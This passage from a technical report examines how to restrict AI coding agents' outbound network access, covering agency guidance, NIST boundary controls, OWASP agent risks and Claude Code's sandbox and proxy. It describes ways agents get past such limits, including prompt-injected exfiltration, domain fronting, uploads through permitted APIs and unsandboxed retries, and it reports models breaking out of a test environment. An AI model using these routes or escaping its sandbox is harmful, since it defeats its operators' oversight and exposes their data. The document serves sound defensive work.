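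The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's NCSC made a similar point in its own summary of the guidance. Slower review would not necessarily be better, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment grew less careful as they saw more prompts.

It is also unclear whether an approval covers a single request or every later transfer to the same destination. The broader reading would bring back the problem of stored approvals described above. The agencies warn elsewhere that attackers can exploit a stale "allow" decision, which is a reason to keep approvals narrow, but they don't apply this warning to network access.

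The agencies mainly advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. System designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, and they may not delegate that decision to the agent. This condition is important because an agent following injected instructions could class its own upload as harmless.

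However, "network egress" is too broad to be a useful class. Reversibility alone doesn't divide it well, because nobody can reliably recall data once a stranger has received it. The operator also has to consider the destination and what the agent might send.

An operator who reasons this way ends up with an allowlist, a denylist and default-ask for everything else, much as NVIDIA recommended in January. But the agencies give only the criteria, and a less experienced operator might apply them and class all web browsing as low-impact because the agent is only reading pages, overlooking that the agent can send data out in a web address.

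The guidance suggests two more ways to reduce the load on human reviewers. Several agents can jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, which leaves human approval for high-stakes actions. Operators can also have a second agent check new tasks against policy. Both would save time, but injected text that deceives one model may deceive another, especially if they read the same material. The agencies also want agents to stop and consult a person in uncertain situations. This helps when an agent recognizes that it is uncertain, but a deceived agent may not detect any problem.

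### Later advice from the same agencies

New Zealand's NCSC published *Frontier AI* (2026) on 18 June, for network defenders facing software flaws that advanced models have found. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* attributes what appears to be the same guidance to the UK agency. According to the article, the guidance advises limiting what an AI system can access when it is used to search for software flaws, and ideally using it only in testing or development environments.

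On 24 July, ASD (2026) responded to an OpenAI test in which models broke out of their testing environment and reached the internet. It recommended isolating agents and strictly controlling interactions between systems and environments, but gave no specific rule for outbound traffic. It referred readers to the May guidance. Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that ASD did so again in August, after an assistant altered a gym's bookings.

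The UK's NCSC went further on 20 August, when it issued interim advice telling organisations to deny agents network access by default where possible and to permit only the connections they require. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency published the advice as a blog post, and formal guidance will replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the most detailed account. The advice is mainly for organisations building environments where agents will have considerable autonomy.

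Human approval has a narrower role here than in May. If an agent needs internet access and an allowlist cannot give enough control, a proxy that understands the protocol or service can hold any communication that falls outside agreed boundaries until a person approves it. Routine connections within those boundaries need no approval. This largely solves the problem of too many approval requests, provided the operator sets the boundaries well.

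The NCSC also set out a four-level scale for network restrictions. The lowest level is unrestricted access, and the highest combines no external network access with a locally hosted model. The local model matters because an agent that uses a cloud model needs at least one open outbound channel. PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork, described above, sent files out through such a channel. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment the most robust option, with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand.

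Two other recommendations concern what happens after a control fails. Organisations should make an agent's activity easy for outsiders to attribute, for example by putting identifying information in its outbound communications, so that the owner of a website it disturbs can find out whom to contact. They should also be able to halt agents immediately, which may mean cutting their network access and their connection to the model as well as stopping the agent program. Turner also reports that the NCSC warned of agents finding and exploiting weaknesses in their own sandboxes, and advised several layers of isolation with regular checks.

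In September, ASD added controls for agents to its *Information Security Manual*, a numbered catalogue of security measures. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) describes a stricter rule on human approval. The earlier version had AI applications flag actions that an organisation defined as risky. The new one, ISM-2113, requires approval before any sensitive or high-impact action, but doesn't mention network egress as an example.

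Another new control, ISM-2157, limits each tool to actions that both the user's access rights and the agent's task permit. If a user can read the whole customer database but the task concerns one account, the tool should read only that account. This reduces what an attacker could steal through an open connection, but it doesn't restrict the connection itself.

The September changes don't include an allowlist of network destinations for agents, though the manual's general network controls may still cover their traffic. ASD calls for a register recording each agent's owner, purpose, credentials, tools, permissions and data repositories, but doesn't require it to list the destinations an agent may contact. ISM-2159 requires central logging of agents' external requests. An investigator could use those logs to find out where an agent sent data, but only after the data had left.

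## How NIST, OWASP and ETSI controls apply to agents

Unlike the joint guidance, NIST's older and more general *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) states a default-deny rule for network connections. It is a catalogue of controls, which are numbered security measures that laws, contracts or audits can require by reference. It mainly binds US federal agencies. The network controls in the fifth revision, issued in 2020, don't mention AI agents, but they still apply to them because they cover traffic that crosses a system's boundary, whatever program sends it.

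Each control has a base text, and many have numbered additions called enhancements. Many controls also contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which systems a rule covers or how often to repeat a test. How these controls apply to agents depends a good deal on what the organisation fills in.

### Boundary protection

The base control, SC-7, requires an organisation to monitor and control communications at its system's external boundary and at important internal boundaries. The system may connect to outside networks only through managed interfaces, where a device such as a firewall or gateway applies the organisation's rules. The organisation must also separate the public-facing parts of the system from the internal network.

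None of this specifies which outbound connections to refuse. An organisation whose firewall logs web traffic and lets nearly all of it out could plausibly argue that it meets the base control. *System and Communications Protection*, a page from FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for government use, reproduces the same wording from the May 2026 version of the catalogue. The one note FedRAMP adds is about traffic from public-facing components into internal networks, not outbound traffic.

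The enhancement SC-7(5) adds a rule to deny traffic by default and allow it by exception. NIST explains that this rule covers outbound as well as inbound traffic, and that only "essential and approved" connections should remain.

However, the organisation chooses whether SC-7(5) applies at its managed interfaces, to particular systems, or both. If a company applies it only at the edge of its network, the allowlist has to serve every employee, so it will probably include webmail, file-sharing sites and code-hosting sites. The company has met the control, but an agent inside the network can reach all of these sites, which is far more access than its task needs. To get a narrower allowlist for the agent, the company has to treat the agent's environment as a system with its own boundary. NIST's text allows this, since it lists virtualisation systems among the possible managed interfaces.

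Under SC-7(8), an organisation specifies which internal traffic to which outside networks must pass through authenticated proxy servers. NIST notes that a proxy can log connections, block particular web addresses, IP addresses and domain names, and hold lists of authorised and unauthorised websites. It also warns that a proxy can enable man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone between two parties reads or alters their traffic. When a company runs several agents, requiring each one to identify itself to the proxy makes it possible to give a research agent and a coding agent different allowlists.

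SC-7(10) requires the organisation to prevent the exfiltration of information, whether intentional or not, and to run exfiltration tests at an interval it chooses. NIST lists techniques that might help, but leaves the choice of technique to the organisation.

### Which baselines include each control

Few organisations need every control in the catalogue, so NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* lists a starting set for each of three impact levels. A system's impact is low, moderate or high depending on how much harm a security failure could cause.

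| Control | What it asks for | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-7 | Monitor and control traffic at boundaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SC-7(4) | Set a traffic policy, then record and review exceptions | No | Yes | Yes |
| SC-7(5) | Deny by default, allow by exception | No | Yes | Yes |
| SC-7(7) | Keep remote devices from using a second, uncontrolled connection | No | Yes | Yes |
| SC-7(8) | Route chosen traffic through authenticated proxies | No | Yes | Yes |
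| SC-7(18) | Stay secure when a boundary device fails | No | No | Yes |
| SC-7(9) | Detect and deny outgoing traffic that threatens outsiders | No | No | No |
| SC-7(10) | Prevent exfiltration and test for it | No | No | No |
| SC-7(12) | Protect the boundary on individual machines | No | No | No |

The low baseline suits agents poorly because it has no deny-by-default rule. The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, and an organisation that follows this advice might also class the agent's system as low impact. But a low-risk task can still expose sensitive data, so most coding agents probably belong in at least the moderate category.

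### An agent that needs two outside services

Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs in a copy of a project on a virtual machine. It needs access to one package registry and the API of the company that hosts its model. Its owner follows the moderate baseline and treats the virtual machine as a system with its own boundary.

Applying SC-7(5) then produces an allowlist with two entries, one hostname for each service. If the agent follows a malicious instruction like the one in the Codex example, the upload to httpbin.org fails, and so does a reverse shell to an attacker's server.

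SC-7(8) requires traffic for both services to go through a proxy, and the base control, SC-7, prohibits any route that avoids a managed interface, so a program can't simply bypass the proxy.

Changes to the list fall under SC-7(4), which requires a traffic policy for each interface with an outside telecommunications service. The organisation has to record a business reason and a duration for every exception to the policy, review the exceptions, and remove those that no longer have a reason. If the agent needs a documentation site for a week, somebody writes down why and removes the entry afterwards. This is looser than the fresh approval that NVIDIA's red team wants for each exception, but it may be more realistic for an agent that runs unattended. It is also much safer than a permission that a developer grants once and forgets.

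SC-7(4) also requires organisations to prevent unauthorised exchanges of control plane traffic with outside networks. Control plane traffic is the messages that keep a network running, and NIST includes DNS in it. In this example the proxy can look up the two hostnames itself, so the virtual machine needs no outside DNS service. Injected text then can't make the agent send data out in a DNS lookup, provided the proxy checks each name against its allowlist before looking it up.

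If the system were high impact, SC-7(18) would require it to stay secure when a boundary device fails. If the proxy crashed, for example, the agent would have to lose its connection rather than get a direct one. This requirement seems worth adopting at moderate impact too, because an agent that loses its connection may look for another way to finish the task.

The owner could arguably use default-ask instead, since no unlisted connection goes ahead until somebody approves it. But NIST requires connections to be essential as well as approved, and a developer who has already answered dozens of prompts in a session is unlikely to consider whether the next connection is essential. A default-ask system would fit the control better if the person approving connections had the authority to change the policy and each decision were recorded.

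Even with all these controls working, the agent could leak the source code. Injected text might make the agent send files to the model provider under the attacker's account, as in PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork. If the registry accepts uploads, the agent might publish the code as a package. Both hostnames are on the list, so SC-7(5) permits both transfers.

### What the baselines leave out

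Enhancement SC-7(10) addresses those leaks, but none of the three baselines includes it. An organisation can therefore meet the high baseline without testing whether its agent can be made to send out a secret.

The techniques NIST suggests under SC-7(10) suit agents to different degrees. Watching for beaconing, the regular signals that malicious software sends to whoever controls it, could catch an attacker's program that the agent has started. Comparing traffic with its expected volume and type is harder with agents because their behaviour varies from run to run. Devices that enforce protocol formats would probably miss a well-formed upload. Singh and Srinivasa found that data loss prevention tools can miss an altered copy of a secret.

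The most dependable suggestion, though also the crudest, is to disconnect outside network interfaces except when a task explicitly needs them. In the example, the owner could let the agent fetch its packages first and then remove the registry from the allowlist while the agent works, much as the UK's NCSC advises for high-risk work. The agent could then reach only the model's API.

The tests may be more useful than the list of techniques, because an assessor can check whether an organisation ran a test and what happened, while nobody can show that exfiltration is impossible. For the coding agent, a tester might plant a fake access key in the project and try to send it out through the model's API, the registry and DNS. A startup check like the one in Arctic-SWE would miss leaks through the API and the registry, because it only tries addresses that the sandbox should block.

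SC-7(9) calls for organisations to detect and deny outgoing traffic that threatens other people's systems, and to audit which internal user was behind each denied communication. NIST's examples are floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a site, forged source addresses and malicious code. An agent that submits a false form on a stranger's website does none of these things, and its request looks like any other visitor's. So this enhancement covers only part of the threat from agents that exceed their task. The audit requirement works well for agents if the organisation can trace an agent's request to the person who started the agent.

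A related enhancement, SC-5(1), restricts people's ability to launch denial-of-service attacks on other systems. NIST mentions boundary devices that block outbound traffic to potential targets as one way to do this. NIST leaves this enhancement out of the baselines too. The baselines focus much more on protecting the organisation from outside systems than on protecting outside systems from the organisation. That was a reasonable priority before organisations ran software that chooses for itself which websites to visit.

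An agent on a developer's laptop can bypass the company's proxy if the laptop uses split tunnelling, which means connecting to the company's network through a virtual private network (VPN) while also sending traffic straight to the internet. SC-7(7) forbids split tunnelling unless the organisation secures it, and NIST warns that it can make a system vulnerable to exfiltration. One safeguard NIST describes is to limit the connection to approved addresses and give the user no control over the setting. NVIDIA's red team similarly banned agents from changing configuration files.

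Other controls that resemble an agent's sandbox are also absent from the baselines. SC-7(12) covers protection on individual machines, such as a firewall on a notebook computer. CM-7(6) covers confined environments with limited privileges, and CM-7(7) covers running code in protected environments. An organisation that follows a baseline without adding to it could have a well-guarded network edge and no sandbox around the agent. All the baselines include process isolation (SC-39), which keeps programs on a machine apart but doesn't restrict which hosts they may contact.

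### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST addresses gaps of this kind with overlays, which are sets of controls that it selects and adapts for a particular technology or situation. An overlay can fill in blanks in a control's text, change its wording or add advice on how to apply it. In 2025 NIST began the series Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), with planned use cases for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

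NIST's project page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft overlay for agents and still describes all five use cases as proposed. It lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026. The October update renamed the project COSIS because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

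The schedule has also slipped. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue drafts of the introductory volume and the predictive AI overlay by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026, but neither appears on the October page. The agent overlay, a single volume for single-agent and multi-agent use, is planned last, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Organisations deploying agents now will have to adapt the general controls themselves.

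NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an agent as a system that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. It describes a multi-agent system as several agents that coordinate their actions. Neither description mentions outbound traffic.

The January outline gives a better idea of what the agent volume might look like, although it covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. In it, NIST assumes an organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place, and lists only the controls that address risks specific to the AI system. Deny by default and proxy routing are in the moderate baseline. If NIST takes the same approach for agents, it may assume those two controls are in place and say little about them.

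That would be a mistake, insofar as the baseline lets the organisation choose where the deny rule applies. A company could comply with SC-7(5) by applying the rule at its network edge, and its agents could still reach every site that its staff use. A useful overlay for agents would apply the rule to each agent's environment. NIST could do this without a new control, since its proposed format has a place for recommended values. It has also asked for comments on the assumption about the moderate baseline and said it would revisit that assumption.

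The outline includes SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration, which NIST adds because the moderate baseline lacks it. Here, exfiltration mainly means extracting a model's algorithms, data structures or training data by using the application. A test might check whether an attacker can feed the model data that makes it reveal more of what it learned in training. How often to test depends on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

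In that attack the information leaves through the model's normal answers, so an outbound allowlist would do little against it. It is closer to what NVIDIA's testers did when they coaxed credentials out of agents in conversation. An agent needs SC-7(10) for this attack and also because it can open connections and send other people's data through them. NIST would therefore have to write new advice for the agent volume, because the predictive AI text omits the threat that most guidance on agents addresses.

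NIST's outline mentions AI agents once, where it says that least privilege applies to them and other machines as well as to people. It suggests giving each service its own identity and restricting service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources, but it doesn't list network destinations. A reader can extend least privilege to network connections, but neither the outline nor the joint guidance does so.

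SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands, is another example of how hard it is to apply older controls to language models. NIST says that systems should parse incoming data for system-level commands, much as they detect SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. This may work for a model that reads sensor data or structured forms, but it would be much weaker for an agent that reads email, for the reason Reddy and Gujral gave in discussing EchoLeak.

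### OWASP's risks and ETSI's baseline

OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its ranked lists of software security risks, considers agents from an attacker's perspective. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after input from hundreds of experts, and updated its separate taxonomy of agent threats and mitigations to match. Each Top 10 entry names a risk and has a code beginning with ASI. Limiting an agent's outbound connections reduces several of these risks but rarely eliminates them.

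The closest match is ASI01, agent goal hijack. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as malicious content that changes an agent's objectives or decisions. OWASP's example is EchoLeak. An allowlist can stop stolen data from reaching an unlisted server, but the agent's goal has still changed.

ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation, covers agents that use legitimate tools in harmful ways. TechRepublic attributes it to ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, lists data exfiltration, unsafe operations and hijacked workflows among the results in its *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*. OWASP's example, Amazon's AI assistant Amazon Q, involves destructive output rather than data theft. A network rule can block a browser tool from uploading a file to a stranger's site, but it can't stop a command-line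 tool from deleting files on the same machine.

ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, covers agents that reuse, escalate or leak credentials. An outbound limit may keep an access key from leaving the environment, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing the key on a permitted service. Narrowly scoped, short-lived credentials are the better defence against that misuse.

ASI04 covers the supply chain, including compromised tools and prompts. In the two-service example, a malicious package could come from the permitted registry and run on the virtual machine. The allowlist wouldn't prevent the installation, but it would block the package from connecting to its author's server.

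In memory and context poisoning (ASI06), according to Palo Alto Networks, attackers plant false knowledge in an agent's memory or stored documents, which can trigger harmful behaviour in later sessions. This is another reason to avoid stored approvals and to make exceptions expire, as SC-7(4) requires.

OWASP's categories help an organisation work out what an attacker might try, and SP 800-53 gives it controls that an auditor can check. An organisation could combine the two by finding the channel through which data would leave under each risk, then testing whether SC-7(5) or SC-7(10) closes it in practice. For ASI01, testers would plant an instruction in a document and see where the agent tries to connect. The two-service agent would need at least one test with an unlisted server and one with each permitted service.

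ETSI, a European standards organisation, has a baseline security standard, EN 304 223, for AI systems in general, while OWASP's list is specifically about agents. A customer can't learn which hosts a particular agent may contact from a supplier's statement that it meets the ETSI standard, because the permitted hosts depend on the agent's task. The customer should ask for the allowlist, and ask who can change it and whether it applies to the agent's child processes.

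### Results, rules and mechanisms

General controls tend to state the result an organisation should achieve, while guidance written for agents tends to name the mechanism. NVIDIA's January post, for instance, covers operating-system enforcement, DNS resolvers and the configuration files that an attacker could use to escape. But the controls in SP 800-53 vary in how specific they are. SC-7(10) specifies a result, SC-7(5) sets a rule, and SC-7(8) names the proxy as the means of enforcing it.

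The broad wording helps the controls stay relevant. NIST's SC-7(5) does not mention agents, but it still describes a good network policy for them. A text that named particular products or attack methods in 2020 would look dated by now. The controls are also numbered, so they are easy to put into a contract, and an assessor can ask for evidence on each one.

NIST SP 800-53 is stricter in some respects than the agent guidance. It calls for a reason and an end date for exceptions, a safe state when a boundary device fails, and repeated exfiltration tests. NVIDIA recommends regular sandbox checks, but the joint guidance of May 2026 has no comparable rule for testing outbound limits. Anyone writing a policy for agents could usefully adopt all three NIST measures.

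The boundary controls in SC-7 don't describe how an agent can get around them. They don't mention that an agent can write a hook that runs outside its sandbox, that people stop reading approval prompts, or that an attacker can use a permitted API under a different account. An experienced security team might work this out from the general text, but a team deploying its first agent probably wouldn't. That team could fill in the blanks NIST leaves in the control in a way that satisfies an auditor but still lets the agent send data almost anywhere.

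## How Anthropic's Claude Code filters traffic on the developer's machine

Claude Code usually runs on the developer's own computer and can run almost any command the developer could type. An optional sandbox limits where those commands can connect. Anthropic documents this sandbox in detail, including its gaps, so readers can check it against the guidance.

### One package install, step by step

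Suppose a developer has enabled the sandbox, works in manual mode, and asks Claude to add a library to a project. Claude runs `npm install`, which has to fetch the library from registry.npmjs.org, a host nobody has approved yet.

1. Claude Code starts the command inside the sandbox, where it has no direct route to the network. On Linux, the command gets its own network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no link to the real ones. On macOS, the Seatbelt framework by default blocks every connection except the one to the sandbox's proxy.
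2. The npm program reads the proxy's address from environment variables. It asks the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, for a connection to registry.npmjs.org.
3. The proxy compares the hostname with its denied and allowed domains. This host is on neither list, so the connection waits.
4. The developer sees a prompt and approves the host.
5. The proxy looks up the host's IP address. It refuses the connection after all if the name leads only to local addresses.
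6. Otherwise the proxy connects to the registry and relays the encrypted traffic without reading it.

The missing direct route matters more than the environment variables, because a program that ignores the proxy has no other way out. In the Arctic-SWE sandboxes described above, the model could delete such variables, but doing so here would gain it nothing. However, some ordinary tools that don't use the proxy settings, including plain SSH and most database drivers, fail even when their host is on the allowlist. UDP traffic can't leave either. DNS lookups normally travel over UDP, and the proxy looks up a name only after approving it, so an attacker can't easily hide data in lookups of unlisted names.

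The check in step 5 deals with hostnames that resolve to addresses in the developer's own environment. Whoever controls a domain chooses the address it resolves to. On many cloud machines, 169.254.169.254 is the address of a metadata service that can issue login credentials to programs on that machine. Until version 2.1.284 of Claude Code, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed hostname resolved to, so a command could have reached that service through an allowed hostname.

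The check is deliberately incomplete. An allowed name may still resolve to a private company address such as 10.0.0.5, because developers need intranet sites. If a command connects directly to an IP address, only the allowlist and the permission mode apply. Claude Code also skips the check when it forwards traffic to a corporate proxy, because the proxy looks up the name itself.

### Who decides about a new host

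The sandbox is off until the developer enables it, and it doesn't run on native Windows. If it can't start, for example because a Linux component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. An administrator or developer can set Claude Code to exit instead, which is closer to what NIST's SC-7(18) requires.

The sandbox's list of allowed domains starts empty, unlike the preset allowlists of some cloud-hosted agents, so each new host must be approved or blocked once the sandbox is on. Who decides depends on the permission mode, which sets how much Claude may do without asking, and on two stricter settings.

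| Mode or setting | Connection to an unlisted host |
|---|---|
| Manual mode | A person approves the host for the session or permanently, or refuses it |
| Auto mode | A reviewing model judges the host together with the command, and approval covers that command only |
| Bypass mode | The connection goes ahead without a prompt |
| Strict allowlist | The proxy refuses the connection in every mode |
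| Managed domains only | The proxy refuses the connection in every mode, and only the administrator's entries count |

In manual mode, "Yes" keeps the host open for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" keeps it open in future sessions too. Both are the kind of stored approval that NVIDIA's red team rejects. Claude Code saves the permanent approval as a rule for its built-in web-fetching tool and also applies that rule to sandboxed commands, so the approval covers more than a user might expect.

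Auto mode comes much closer to what NVIDIA wants. Claude lists the hosts each command needs, and a separate model reviews the list along with the command. Approved hosts stay open only while that command runs. If a command tries to reach a host that no approved command listed, the proxy blocks the connection, and Claude can run the command again with the host added. The weakness is the model that reviews these requests, which still misses some attacks in Apollo Research's tests. Because auto mode is the default, many developers who enable the sandbox will leave most decisions about new hosts to that model.

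Bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, also stops the allowlist from restricting traffic unless one of the two stricter settings is on. Commands can then reach any host that is not on the denylist. A developer might enable the sandbox, write a short allowlist, and then turn on bypass mode because the sandbox seems to make the prompts unnecessary.

### The strict allowlist and the administrator's settings

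With the strict allowlist on, Claude Code denies unlisted connections by default instead of asking about them. Developers can enable it for themselves, and a repository's settings file can't change it. This protects against a hostile repository, because Claude Code normally merges lists from every settings file it loads, including the project's own.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code acted on content from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the fix in each case was to delay reading the project's configuration until the user had accepted the trust prompt.

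An organisation can go further with managed settings, which an administrator distributes through device management software or Anthropic's servers. To enforce an outbound limit, the administrator would combine four of them:

- The sandbox is on for everyone.
- Claude Code refuses to start without a working sandbox.
- Claude can't retry a blocked command outside the sandbox.
- Only the administrator's list of domains counts.

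The retry setting, which is easy to overlook, lets Claude rerun a command without the sandbox after the sandbox blocks a connection and Claude Code reports the refused host. In manual mode, a person must approve the retry unless an existing rule allows the command. For example, a rule that lets `curl` run without a prompt also approves an unsandboxed retry of `curl`. Such rules are common, as Anthropic's usage figures above show.

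Since version 2.1.285, disabling the retry centrally also makes Claude Code ignore repository settings that would loosen the sandbox, such as a list of commands to run outside it. Developers can still exempt commands through their personal settings, and no managed setting specifically locks their list of exempt commands. An exempt command runs without the network proxy, so it can reach any host, including those not on the administrator's list of allowed hosts.

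The administrator's settings therefore protect developers from a misled agent or a hostile project much better than they protect the organisation from its developers. That seems reasonable, since a developer can open an ordinary terminal and connect to anything. An organisation that wants to restrict developers too needs a filter on the device or the company network.

### What runs outside the boundary

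The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. The sandbox's domain allowlist therefore doesn't limit the web-fetching tool, and a rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file may not stop the built-in reading tool. A developer who wants the same restriction to apply to both has to write it in the sandbox settings and in the permission rules.

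Local tool servers and hooks are a larger gap. Tool servers connect an agent to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A local tool server runs as a separate program with all the developer's access, and hooks have the same access. If injected text causes Claude to send a document to a local tool server that can send email, the email doesn't go through the sandbox's proxy.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work. It recommends placing the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary. The lightest option is Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a package that applies the shell sandbox's operating-system limits to a complete program, including its tool servers and hooks. A developer can also use a virtual machine or a container, for which Anthropic publishes an example with a default-deny firewall.

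Isolating the whole Claude Code process closes these gaps but opens another. Claude Code has to call Anthropic's API to reach its model. When only shell commands are sandboxed, it makes that call from outside the sandbox, so the commands' allowlist doesn't need to include the API. When the whole process is isolated, the allowlist must include api.anthropic.com, and every program inside can try to use it. PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork used the same destination. A developer can reduce the problem by also running shell commands in a sandbox with a shorter allowlist inside the container.

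No local boundary changes what Claude Code sends to the model provider in normal use. Prompts and the files Claude reads still go to Anthropic or whichever provider the organisation has chosen.

Claude Code can require the shell sandbox, but it can't require a container. If an organisation shares a container setup with its developers, they can still run Claude Code outside it unless device management software stops them.

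### Why the file limits have to hold as well

By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but they can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. Until the developer adds read restrictions, the network limit is therefore the main safeguard against secrets leaving the computer.

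In a February 2026 exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and post them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only limits on outbound traffic and file access work in such a case, because the instructions came from the user and a classifier had nothing unusual to detect.

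In manual mode, however, the network prompt would go to the employee who has just been deceived into pasting the instructions, so it is a weak safeguard against contacting the outside server. A strict allowlist would block the upload regardless of the employee's judgment, and a read restriction would stop the command from reading the credentials even if the allowlist included the destination.

Claude Code also uses file limits to protect the network limit, as NVIDIA advises. Inside the project folder, it blocks sandboxed commands from changing its settings, the list of tool servers, shell startup files and Git hooks, even when those commands have permission to write to the surrounding folder.

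A developer can switch off file isolation and keep only the network filter. Anthropic offers this option for people who care about where commands connect but not what they write. It warns that a command could then give itself wider access on its next run. Locking the domain list reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

Network control depends on file permissions when a developer exempts a tool from the sandbox. Suppose the developer exempts a script in the project folder because it needs a database that the proxy can't reach. Because the project folder is writable, Claude can edit the script and then run it with full network access. Anthropic suggests a rule that prompts for approval before each run, so that the developer can review the script first.

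### A filter that trusts the hostname

Because Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname it receives and doesn't decrypt traffic by default, a program may be able to reach an unlisted host through domain fronting. A program making an encrypted web request gives the destination's hostname when it asks the proxy for a connection, usually again when it sets up encryption, and again inside the encrypted request, where the receiving server reads it. These names normally match. In domain fronting, the program gives a permitted hostname outside the encryption and a different one inside it. If one provider hosts both sites and routes requests by the inner name, the proxy approves a connection to the permitted site, but the data goes to the other one. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could compare the names and refuse a mismatch.

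If a broad domain such as github.com is allowed, an attacker doesn't need to fake a domain name, because anyone with a GitHub account can receive uploads there. Blocking the domain may be impractical for a developer whose code is on GitHub. The proxy would then have to filter by account, repository or type of request, which it can't read without decrypting the traffic.

PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork led Anthropic to stop treating an allowlist entry as a filter on destinations. Anthropic now describes an entry as a "capability grant", because an attacker can use every function available at a permitted domain. Asking what a stranger with an account at each domain could receive is a better way to review an allowlist than asking whether the company behind the domain is trustworthy.

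Anthropic fixed Cowork with a proxy inside the product's virtual machine that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer. The cloud version of Claude Code uses a similar check for Git. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that verifies that the agent is pushing code only to the configured branch before adding the real GitHub credential.

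Both repairs work because Anthropic knew exactly which requests were legitimate. No such general rule exists for a developer's own machine, so Anthropic leaves this filtering to organisations, which can replace the built-in proxy with one that decrypts and inspects traffic. A company could then allow downloads from all of GitHub but uploads only to its own repositories.

If a company replaces Claude Code's built-in proxy with a custom one, Claude Code's allowlist, denylist, approval prompts and local-address check no longer apply to traffic that goes through the custom proxy. A company that installs a proxy mainly to log traffic, and doesn't recreate those rules, will record connections without blocking any. The company can instead keep Claude Code's filter by having the built-in proxy forward approved connections to the corporate proxy.

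Anthropic's launch announcement said that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", which overstates what this design can do. The current documentation says the sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary. The later wording is right, because a command can still do harm at a permitted site.

### Credential masking

If secrets may leave through a permitted site, one answer is to keep the real secrets away from the commands. Claude Code can remove an environment variable or block a credential file entirely, but then a command that needs the credential can't log in. Masking lets the command use a credential without holding it. For a GitHub access token in the variable `GH_TOKEN`, it works as follows:

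1. The developer marks the variable for masking and names api.github.com as the only host that may receive the real value.
2. Claude Code puts a random-looking placeholder into the variable for that session. Any command that prints the variable sees only the placeholder.
3. A command sends GitHub a request containing the placeholder.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, confirms that the host is on both the allowlist and the token's own list, and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
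5. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it on, and GitHub accepts the login.

If injected text makes the agent send `GH_TOKEN` to an allowed domain that isn't on the list of receiving hosts, that domain receives a useless placeholder. If the developer omits the list, the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every allowed domain, which removes much of the protection.

Programs sign their requests to Amazon's cloud with a secret key, so a program that has only a placeholder key produces an invalid signature. The proxy recognises these requests and signs them again with the real key. It can't re-sign some kinds of request, including streaming uploads, so those fail.

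Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, through a setting that Anthropic still labels experimental. If decryption is off, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, which is inconvenient but safe. To mask only part of a file, the developer writes a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default issues a warning and leaves the whole file readable, which is less safe. Blocking the file is better if it might contain a secret in an unexpected format. On macOS, Claude Code normally blocks marked files instead of masking them.

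The decryption setting lets the proxy insert credentials. It doesn't inspect content for leaks, so source code sent to a permitted host still gets through. Masking can't prevent misuse of a credential at its intended destination, so the developer still needs a token with narrow rights.

NVIDIA's red team recommends the same separation between agents and secrets. Anthropic's cloud sessions offer a version of it through credentials that a session can use but not read, which Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* calls network secrets.

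### Docker's similar limits

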